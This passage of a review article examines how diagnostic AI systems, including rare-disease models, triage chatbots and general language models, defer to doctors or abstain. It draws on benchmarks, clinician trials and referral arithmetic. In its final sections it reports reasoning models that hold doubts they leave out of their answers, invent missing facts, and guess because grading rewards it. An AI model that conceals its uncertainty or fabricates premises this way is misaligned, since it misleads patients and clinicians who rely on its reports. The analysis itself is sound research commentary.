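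Exomiser depends heavily on the quality of its HPO terms. When Yang and colleagues used software to extract the terms from 4,306 hospital records, Exomiser's Recall@1 was only 5.7%. They then kept only the terms that matched the known profile of the patient's disease. Among patients with more than four such terms, the share with the correct disease in the top five rose from 13% to 43%. But choosing those terms requires knowing the diagnosis. Experts who write up a solved case may make a similar selection without intending to, which would help every system that receives the list.

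Yang and colleagues also built a model, RareSeek-R1, by training a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on rare-disease texts and hospital records. Its Recall@1 was 68.4% on the full records but 19.2% on the extracted terms alone. The full records include test results, family history and the effects of earlier treatment, which are missing from a list of symptoms. They can also include the patient's genetic findings, so some may come close to stating the diagnosis, which a first-visit note would not do.

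The same model correctly diagnosed two in three patients from one version of the record and one in five from the other. A hospital therefore cannot take a deferral threshold from one of these studies and apply it to another kind of input.

### What models know about a named disease

A patient's case tests knowledge and reasoning together. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge more directly in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*. They gave six models the names of 10,892 rare conditions, asked for each one's main features and causal genes, and compared the answers with expert-maintained databases.

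The models did better on genes than on symptoms. Claude 3.7 recovered a median of 64% of the known genes for a disease, GPT-4o 61%, and the open models 35% to 50%. The symptom score was the Jaccard index, which is the number of symptoms on both the model's list and the database's, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the database lists 15 symptoms, the model lists 10 and they share two, the index is 2/23, or about 0.09. All six models had a median index below 0.10.

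That measure is harsh because it gives no credit for a term slightly more general than the one in the database. With partial credit for related terms, the median similarity was about 0.55 for the two commercial models. The databases are also incomplete. Groza and colleagues checked 130 model-generated features from body systems that one database did not cover for the disease. Published reports supported 42% of them, another database already listed 27%, and 31% were invalid.

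Similarity to the databases did not correlate meaningfully with how common the disease was. This is surprising, since common diseases presumably appear more often in training text. If this result holds for newer models, a rule to defer whenever the suspected disease is very rare would not pick out the diseases a model has the least information about. Groza and colleagues expect models to do worse on recently described diseases, but they did not test this.

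A language model that can describe a disease accurately when asked about it by name may still fail to suggest it for a patient who has it. The researchers loaded the model-generated profiles into LIRICAL, a traditional ranking program, and tested it on about 8,000 patients. It did as well with Claude's profiles as with Orphanet's. When the researchers gave the same cases directly to the language models, the correct disease was rarely in the top ten for more than 10% of patients. Reese and colleagues got much better results from o1-preview on an earlier version of the same collection, so the result must depend heavily on the model, the prompt or the scoring.

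### Published cases in the training data

Many test cases come from published reports, including the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues drew from 726 publications. These reports may also be in the models' training text, so a model could recall the answer instead of working it out. This should have favoured the language models, so it cannot explain why Exomiser did better. Exomiser may have a similar advantage, though, because experts build its disease profiles from the medical literature, possibly including some of the same papers.

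Specialised systems create further opportunities for leakage. RareSeek-R1's training data included 30,101 published case reports. An agent that searches the web can find the published report on a test patient unless the researchers block access to it.

Leakage could partly explain why DeepRare's results vary. Its Recall@1 was 78% on 40 cases from research papers and 74% on 146 that scientists or patients had shared online, but 29% on 1,875 from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues point out that cases in the literature also tend to be typical and well documented, which makes them easier even without leakage. DeepRare reached 58% on 975 cases newly collected from a Shanghai hospital's own records, where leakage is unlikely, so leakage cannot account for most of the system's success.

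Leakage inflates measured accuracy, and it can also lead a hospital to set its threshold for deferral too low. Suppose a hospital chooses a confidence threshold above which 90% of the system's test answers are right. If a third of those answers came from memorised cases and were all correct, the system was right on only about 85% of the others. New patients' cases won't have been memorised, so about 15% of the answers above the threshold would be wrong, instead of the 10% the hospital expected.

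Testing on cases published after a model's training cutoff, with search limited by date as suggested earlier for new infections, would reduce the risk of memorised answers. Researchers should separate new patients with known diseases from patients with newly described diseases. Both groups test diagnosis without memorised answers, and the second also tests whether the system defers when the disease itself is new to it.

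### Flagging a patient without naming the disease

A system may be able to help without naming a patient's rare disease. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates at a first visit whether a patient has any rare disease. It uses only basic details such as age, along with the patient's medical history and physical examination. A high score would prompt the doctor to consider a genetic test or a referral to a specialist.

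Chen and colleagues assembled 158,666 cases, 38,737 of them rare, from published case reports and Boston hospital records. They named the data set RareBench, but it is unrelated to the 2024 collection of the same name. Ten language models estimated each patient's risk and explained their reasoning. The researchers trained a statistical model to combine the ten estimates, then trained a single small model to reproduce the combined estimate. The small model can run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' records need not leave the hospital.

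On the test cases, RareAlert had an AUROC of 0.917. It flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others, and 82% of its flags were correct. The 82% depends on how many of the patients have a rare disease, which was more than a quarter in the test cases. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 patients in other settings.

| Patients with a rare disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Rare cases missed | Share of flags that are correct |
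|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 210 | 47 | 60 | 82% |
| 50 | 39 | 62 | 11 | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 64 | 2 | 11% |

The last row is probably closest to ordinary first visits, since many people with a rare disease already have a diagnosis or have come about something else. Eight false alarms for each correct flag might be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at the notes, but not if every flagged patient gets exome sequencing.

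RareAlert may also have learned to recognise case reports. Chen and colleagues found their rare cases by searching published reports for rare diseases, and added hospital records from Boston. If most of the common cases came from the hospital, differences in writing style would help the model tell the groups apart, as the source of an X-ray did in the COVID-19 studies. A case report's author also knows the diagnosis and tends to mention details that point to it. A convincing test would take both groups from the same clinic, using notes that doctors wrote before anyone knew the diagnosis.

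In principle, such a detector could flag a disease unknown to medicine, because it does not have to name anything. The study does not test this, because the researchers split the cases at random and the same disease could appear in both the training and test data. With more than 7,000 diseases, Chen and colleagues could instead have put each disease in only one set, as Roy and colleagues did in dermatology.

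*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that searches a hospital's existing health records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease, instead of waiting for them to visit.

### Choosing where to send the patient

After a case is flagged, the doctor must still decide who should see the patient. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on that choice, using the cases of 629 patients. Each model received information that a doctor could obtain at a first visit and picked one of 30 specialties. Two clinicians had decided which specialties were acceptable for each patient, and often accepted more than one.

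Accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 71.4%, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. These figures are less impressive because the patients were concentrated in a few specialties. Answering "neurology" for every patient would have been right at least 44% of the time, and always answering with the most common specialty in each of the five data sets would have scored 69%.

The 78 patients from published case reports are a better test, since no specialty was acceptable for more than a third of them. On these patients the models averaged 59.8%, three nurses averaged 49.1%, and three computer science graduates with no medical training averaged 45.7%. The models seem to have some skill at choosing a specialty. But the nurses had little experience with rare diseases, and the study included no general practitioners, who make this decision in many countries.

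The study also asked each model the same question five times. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, even though it was wrong about 29% of patients. Looking for disagreement among repeated answers, a popular way to detect uncertainty, would have missed most of the errors here.

A complete hand-over requires flagging the patient and choosing a suitable department. If RareAlert flagged 78% of patients with a rare disease and a model chose an acceptable specialty for 71% of those, about 55% would reach the right department. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different patients. When no specialty clearly fits, the model could refer the patient to a general clinic for undiagnosed illness, without guessing which organ is involved.

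### Cases that arrive in stages

Most of these benchmarks present all the available evidence at once, but a doctor usually has to decide which evidence to collect. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models 29 teaching cases in stages. The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference, and were not limited to rare diseases. Each model first had to give a differential diagnosis (the set of diseases that could explain the symptoms), then answer questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

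*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model was more than 90% accurate on the final diagnosis but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis.

The two figures probably use different scoring. For the failure rate, an answer counts as wrong unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. By that standard, every model failed on the final diagnosis less than 40% of the time, and the best failed 9% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*. The 90% figure for every model therefore seems to include partial credit.

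Accuracy on the differential diagnosis was around 75% with partial credit, according to a commentary on the medical website Peter Attia MD. That is compatible with a failure rate above 80%. For example, if a model judges each of a question's six options correctly 75% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right only 0.75⁶ ≈ 18% of the time and fails 82% of the time.

A similar range, 64% to 78%, also appears in reports of the study, but it refers to a combined score, not accuracy. The score is the area of a five-sided shape that shows a model's accuracy on five kinds of question. Area grows with the square of length, so a model with 85% accuracy on all five would score 0.85², or 72%.

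Rao and colleagues conclude that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate is weak evidence for this, because a model also fails if it makes the opposite mistake of adding one unnecessary disease to an otherwise perfect list. The researchers also did not compare the models with humans, and they left optional reasoning settings off. Newer models with those settings on might do considerably better.

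Even so, the gap between the stages matters for deferral. After each stage, the researchers gave the models the next batch of findings, whether or not the models had suggested looking for them. In a clinic, someone has to consider a disease before anyone orders a biopsy for it. Pathologists could recognise the Brussels woman's disease once they had a sample of her skin, and a model that read their report would probably have named it too, but her twelve years of delay came before that report existed.

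### Turning a diagnosis benchmark into a test of deferral

DeepRare's average Recall@1 of 57% means that its first answer is wrong for 43 patients in 100. The correct disease is second or third for eight of them, but for the other 35, a doctor who investigated all three candidates would still not find it. Recall@1 does not measure whether the system gave any warning that its answer might be wrong.

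The table uses the penalties from the earlier example of Chow's rule, 10 for an error and 2 for a deferral. The third and fourth rows are hypothetical.

| Policy for 100 patients | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 57 | 43 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Defer the least confident half | 45 | 5 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Defer exactly the errors | 57 | 0 | 43 | 0.9 |

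With these penalties, always answering is worse than never answering. The system becomes worth using when its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. Any such benchmark should therefore first add a confidence score for every case. Researchers could then draw a risk-coverage curve without collecting data from new patients.

The second addition is patients for whom no rare disease on the system's list is correct. Nearly all the diagnosis benchmarks in this section contain only patients with a confirmed rare disease, so a system never scores higher by reporting that nothing fits. Researchers could add patients with common illnesses, as Chen and colleagues did, and patients who remain undiagnosed after thorough investigation by specialists. They could also withhold a disease from an agent's databases and search results, ideally one described after the model's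 training cutoff.

Benchmarks should also let the system request a test. DeepRare's 168 hospital cases already contain the necessary data. DeepRare's errors would carry an average penalty of 6.0 per patient from symptoms alone and 3.1 with the exome. Ordering an exome for every patient would be worthwhile if the penalty for each test were below 2.9. A system that could identify which patients needed an exome would do better still, and researchers could score its requests by comparing its answers before and after the test.

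Finally, a benchmark needs to record how the person the AI defers to would do on the same patients. In the comparison with specialists, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 64.4% of patients, and the physicians did so for 54.6%. We can't tell from these averages whether deferring to a physician would help. If the physicians were right only about patients whom DeepRare also diagnosed correctly, deferring could not raise accuracy above 64.4%. If their errors were independent of DeepRare's, a perfect rule for choosing between DeepRare and a typical physician could reach about 84%. Zhao and colleagues could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the results for each patient.

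## What happens when a person takes over: trials and systems in use

Deferring to a doctor helps less when doctors and AI systems find the same patients difficult. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) gives some evidence that they do. Researchers at a hospital in Chengdu removed the diagnoses from the admission records of 158 patients, who each had one of nine rare blood diseases, and asked seven language models to list the ten most likely diseases for each patient. They also scored the admitting doctors' diagnoses from 1 to 5. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, listed the right disease for 70.3% of patients. Doctors and models tended to succeed on the same patients, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (0 would mean no relation and 1 the same ranking).

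The records may explain part of that correlation. A doctor who suspects the right disease looks for its typical signs and writes them down, and those notes then become the model's input. The overlap was also far from complete. For some patients the doctor was entirely right and the model's list missed the disease, while for others the model found a disease the doctor had overlooked, so a good rule for choosing between the doctor's diagnosis and the model's would still help.

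### The RaDaR trial

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do with a model's suggestions in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. Their model, RaDaR, has 32 billion parameters and is small enough for many hospitals to run on their own computers. They randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, and 76 finished. The search-only group was not allowed to use any language model.

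Each physician received five cases from a pool of 50 real patients with rare diseases. The case notes stopped before the diagnosis or the test that would have confirmed it. Physicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then tried again with their assigned help, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The last row of the table was calculated from the published percentages.

| | Search only | Search and RaDaR |
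|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Share of wrong answers with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Confident wrong answers, as a share of all cases | 19.5% | 33.3% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32) without taking extra time. But the physicians who used it were much more confident when they were wrong. Out of 100 cases, wrong diagnoses fell from 72 to 51, while confident wrong diagnoses rose from about 20 to 33.

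A tool that makes doctors more accurate can also stop them from asking for help, which matters because a doctor who is unsure can order another test or refer the patient. If physicians referred every case in which they lacked high confidence, the search-only group would refer about 52 of its 72 wrong diagnoses, and the RaDaR group only 17 of its 51. If the specialists solved more than about 61% of these misdiagnosed cases, the search-only group would have fewer errors than the RaDaR group. However, it would also send the specialists many more patients, and a confidence rating in an online study is only a rough guide to whom a doctor would refer.

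The paper does not separate cases where RaDaR was right from cases where it was wrong. Physicians may have trusted its wrong suggestions, or just felt more confident after consulting it.

The first row of accuracies shows that an ordinary doctor can be a poor choice to defer to. Unaided, these physicians, who had a median of four years' experience, were right about one patient in eight. On 211 records from the hospital that supplied the trial's cases, RaDaR included the right disease in its top five 67% of the time. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, shows an even wider gap. In that trial, 85.3% of students with a language model correctly diagnosed a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of blood vessels, compared with none of those without one.

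Chen and colleagues also traced 113 patients whom two specialist centres eventually diagnosed. On average, a doctor first suspected the right disease 46 months after symptoms began, and 40 of those months passed before the patient's first visit to the centre. Earlier referral could therefore have saved these patients a lot of time, though the study leaves out anyone the centres failed to diagnose.

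When the researchers ran RaDaR on the patients' records visit by visit, it listed the right disease before the doctors suspected it in 61% of cases. The potential time saved averaged 1.9 months. But RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at every visit, and all the patients had a rare disease, so the result doesn't show how many needless tests those lists would cause among ordinary patients.

### Confident wrong advice

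The Chengdu researchers also tested what doctors do when the model's list is wrong. They recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels of experience, and gave each five cases. The physicians made a diagnosis from the record, revised it after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten suggestions, and revised it again after seeing the model's reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of recent residents and of senior doctors from other specialties. Blood specialists, whose initial diagnoses were better, did not improve significantly.

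In the study, the model's output counts as "biased" when its list lacks the right disease. With such a list, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were 46 times as high, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. The outcome also combines physicians who were wrong all along with those who abandoned a correct diagnosis, and a list without the right disease was unlikely to have corrected the first group. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a wrong list misleads physicians, though it is good evidence that such a list does not help them.

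Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Physicians rated the wrong lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that anyone spotted the error in time.

A trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives clearer evidence of harm. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

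Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the flawed advice didn't affect scores on the three unaltered cases, scores on the other three were about 28 points lower. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

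All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course did not fully protect them, but we can't tell whether it helped because the trial had no untrained group. A trial could test this by randomly assigning the training as well as the errors.

Stating doubt in words may do more. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public answer medical questions using a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect. The participants were lay people answering factual questions, so doctors might react differently. The approach also requires a model that expresses doubt about the answers more likely to be wrong. If it hedged every answer,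 readers wouldn't know which ones to check.

### When the system withholds its answer

Most research on deferral, including the estimates for CoDoC, assumes that when a system withholds its answer, the doctor decides as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

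The clinicians treated patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other, the system replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so this system was much better at detecting its own errors than a real one would be. They also withheld a few correct predictions so that the system would not be perfect.

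The results cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions reduced unneeded treatments to the level seen without AI, but missed treatments were still as common as when clinicians saw wrong advice. Clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative, but some may still have taken its absence as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the withheld ones.

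Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise from 31%. The researchers assigned clinicians to the two AI groups at random, so tiredness cannot explain why both groups missed treatments equally often.

The message raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, and by 13 points among the others. Practice with such tools may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

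If a hospital trains a deferral rule on records made without AI, it may overestimate doctors' accuracy on the cases the system hands over. The hospital should measure that accuracy again after doctors start receiving the system's messages. The wording of the messages might also matter, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only one. A system that displays "eczema: likely" without mentioning lymphoma encourages the same mistake, while "lymphoma has not been ruled out" might not.

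### Devices that work without a doctor

A few approved devices diagnose on their own within a narrow scope. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs taken at ordinary clinics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. It gives one of three results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, test again in a year, or images too poor to judge. In the trial behind its approval, it made no diagnosis for about 4% of patients. For the rest, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 91%.

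That abstention depends on image quality. A sharp photograph of an eye with some other disease passes the check, and if the eye has no diabetic damage, the device may well recommend another test in a year. People therefore have to keep such patients from being screened with the device. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a warning not to use it to screen for other diseases, and clinics are not supposed to use it on patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

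ChestLink, which has European approval, leaves far more cases to people. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and a radiologist reads the rest. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, leaving 91% for the radiologists. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99%, yet 8% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal, because so many of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. Only one of the ten misses was critical.

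ChestLink's design suits unfamiliar diseases better than IDx-DR's, because an X-ray showing a new disease only has to look different from a healthy one to reach a radiologist. But this design saves little work.

The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service, can pass a patient to a nurse. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini on a small set of invented patients. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to the emergency department. The NHS checker sent four there and recommended a call from a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. The study counts this as an error but describes the call as a safety net. Whether the call would protect such a patient depends on how soon the nurse rings and whether the nurse recognises the problem.

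Regulators ask for human oversight more clearly than they ask for abstention. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. It requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard its output. It does not require the system to report its confidence or decline a case. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI requests feedback and imposes no duties on manufacturers. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, read these and similar documents as expecting developers to describe uncertainty and deferral for each case, which goes further than the text of Article 14, at least.

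Tang and Chen's own experiment shows why a rule about calibration would not be enough. They trained a model to give probabilities for a list of possible answers about medical images. On a classification task, its calibration error was 8 percentage points, compared with 26 for a similar model that wrote its answers as text. After they added "none" to every list, the model gave that option an average probability of 40% when its decision was right and 17% when it was wrong. A doctor who treated a high probability of "none" as a warning would have been more likely to check the model's correct decisions than its wrong ones.

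### Patients who ask a chatbot

Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot may have no doctor to check the answer. The chatbot defers by telling the person how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested this advice from OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions, made 16 versions of each, and asked the tool whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

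ChatGPT Health chose an option that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

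The asthma responses are still worrying. The tool noted the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It recognised textbook emergencies but missed this one, where the danger was that the illness was likely to get worse. When a patient has an unfamiliar disease, a finding that does not fit should raise concern rather than be dismissed.

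The tool also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by sending them to a scheduled appointment.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test produced part of the problem. Its prompt required a single-letter answer and forbade clarifying questions. They gave the four emergency descriptions to six other models. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt and 50% when the models answered a more natural message in their own words. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category.

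In a separate asthma example, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Across the four emergency descriptions, 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. This can be a useful way to defer if the patient can check it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results cast doubt on the 52% figure but can't replace it.

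Stated confidence would not have helped identify the emergencies that chatbots under-triaged in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of those cases, and 95.6% of their 1,665 confidence ratings overall were high.

Written descriptions also leave out the patient's part in the conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with members of the public. According to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the model did well on its own but much worse when real people supplied the information. Users left out details or misread the first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term. People with an undiagnosed disease may be especially likely to leave out details,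 since nobody has told them which of their symptoms belong together.

The Chengdu study cites a news report of one success story, in which a boy saw 17 doctors over three years before his family used ChatGPT to identify his rare neurological disease. The family already had doctors' recorded findings, which most people lack at the start of an illness. Newspapers also have little reason to report cases in which a chatbot suggests the wrong disease. No study appears to have followed patients with undiagnosed illnesses who consult chatbots and counted how often the chatbots led them to the right disease and how often to the wrong one.

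### What a referral costs

Finding one more patient with a rare disease usually means referring many who do not have it. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, the number of referrals for each true case found is

1 + [(1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)] ÷ (*p* × sensitivity).

Suppose that software checks 10,000 people with an eczema-like rash for lymphoma and catches 80% of the true cases.

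| True cases | Specificity | Referrals | Cases found | Referrals per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 575 | 80 | 7 |
| 10 | 90% | 1,007 | 8 | 126 |
| 10 | 95% | 508 | 8 | 63 |
| 10 | 99% | 108 | 8 | 13 |
| 1 | 95% | 501 | 0.8 | 626 |

In the third row, which has error rates close to RareAlert's, raising the sensitivity to 100% would lower the number of referrals per case only from 63 to 51. Raising the specificity to 99% would lower it to 13. For a rare disease, most of the workload comes from people who are healthy or have a common illness.

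*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial covering 9,347 patient visits, put the cost of its language model at four cents per patient. Checking all 10,000 people at that price would cost $400, far less than the 508 appointments.

With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 2 for a deferral, 63 referrals would carry a total penalty of 126 to prevent one error with a penalty of 10. The referrals are worthwhile only if missing the disease is at least 63 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. That is easy to believe for a lymphoma that doctors would otherwise treat as eczema for twelve years, but would be hard to defend for a harmless rash.

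The extra referrals can also make other patients wait longer. Spread over a year, 508 referrals add about ten a week. If a clinic can see 50 new patients a week and already receives 48 referrals, the extra ten will make its waiting list grow by eight people a week. After a year, new patients would wait about eight weeks longer, including any with lymphoma whose own doctors had noticed something wrong.

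To shorten the queue, a dermatologist might first spend a few minutes looking at photographs of the 508 patients and call in only those whose photographs look suspicious. If this kept 80% of the true cases and 10% of the others, the clinic would see 56 people and find about six lymphomas, or one for every nine appointments. But the two steps together would miss nearly four of the ten cases instead of two.

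These figures assume that the person who takes over makes the right diagnosis. If specialists recognised 69% of the lymphomas sent to them, the 508 referrals would produce between five and six diagnoses, or one for every 92 patients. Clinicians in the respiratory study gave 69% of needed treatments without AI and 58% after the system deferred. If the specialists' recognition rate fell by the same amount, each diagnosis would take 109 referrals, even with no change in the software's accuracy.

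## What the medical results imply for general-purpose models

General-purpose language models answer questions on any subject, and many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks such as writing software or sending email with little supervision. Some of the medical findings do not apply to them because they have no fixed list of answers. The arithmetic of referrals still applies, because a system that looks for a rare event of any kind will raise mostly false alarms. Researchers have directly tested whether general-purpose models also answer when they should abstain.

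### Unanswerable questions outside medicine

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets totalling more than 35,000 questions, on subjects from mathematics to moral dilemmas. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or have an answer that has changed since the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, to measure how often models abstain needlessly.

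A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The definition of abstention was broad, since a caveat or a remark that something was missing could count.

The 20 models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but on MediQ, a set based on clinical intake conversations, they almost never abstained when they should have. Increasing model size hardly helped, as Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

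Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, where it raised accuracy. The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, a model sometimes invented one and used it to solve the problem.

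Two pairs of models are a small sample, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of several open models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, and the reasoning versions tended to be worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), strong commercial and open models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Some detected that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. AbstentionBench results for the strongest models of late 2026 do not appear to be public.

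This agrees with the medical exam tests, where the models that answered best were often poor at abstaining. It also resembles the behavior of DeepRare, which keeps searching until one of its candidate diagnoses fits.

Most questions in AbstentionBench have a gap or a false premise that a careful reader could find in the text. But a patient with a novel disease may have a complete record in which every symptom has a familiar name. The closest match in the benchmark is a set of questions whose answers changed after the models were trained, because nothing in the wording reveals the problem. On that set, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less when they should have.

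### Hidden doubt or missing knowledge

Better instructions or training might be enough for a model that detects a problem but does not report it, while a model that detects nothing needs new information or a separate novelty score. Several results suggest that models often detect missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had detected that a problem was unsolvable, even when their answers did not mention it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains, which would be surprising if the model had to learn a new skill.

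*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models that read both images and text. With ordinary prompts they answered nearly every unanswerable question, but a strongly worded instruction to abstain raised their success on these questions from 1% to 41%. The paper concludes that the models suppress signals of uncertainty rather than lack them. The rise alone does not establish that, because a model that abstained at random on 41% of all questions would show the same rise. Abstention would also have to rise much more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues have better evidence, since their instruction increased abstention without much increasing the share of abstentions that were needless.

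When a disease is novel, a model's reasoning may contain no unstated doubt about the diagnosis. A model that has never encountered VEXAS syndrome could treat relapsing polychondritis as a good explanation throughout its reasoning, and an instruction to be honest about uncertainty would have no effect.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual grading teaches models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when *p* is 1%. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

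They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question's instructions. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 0.8, the penalty is 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

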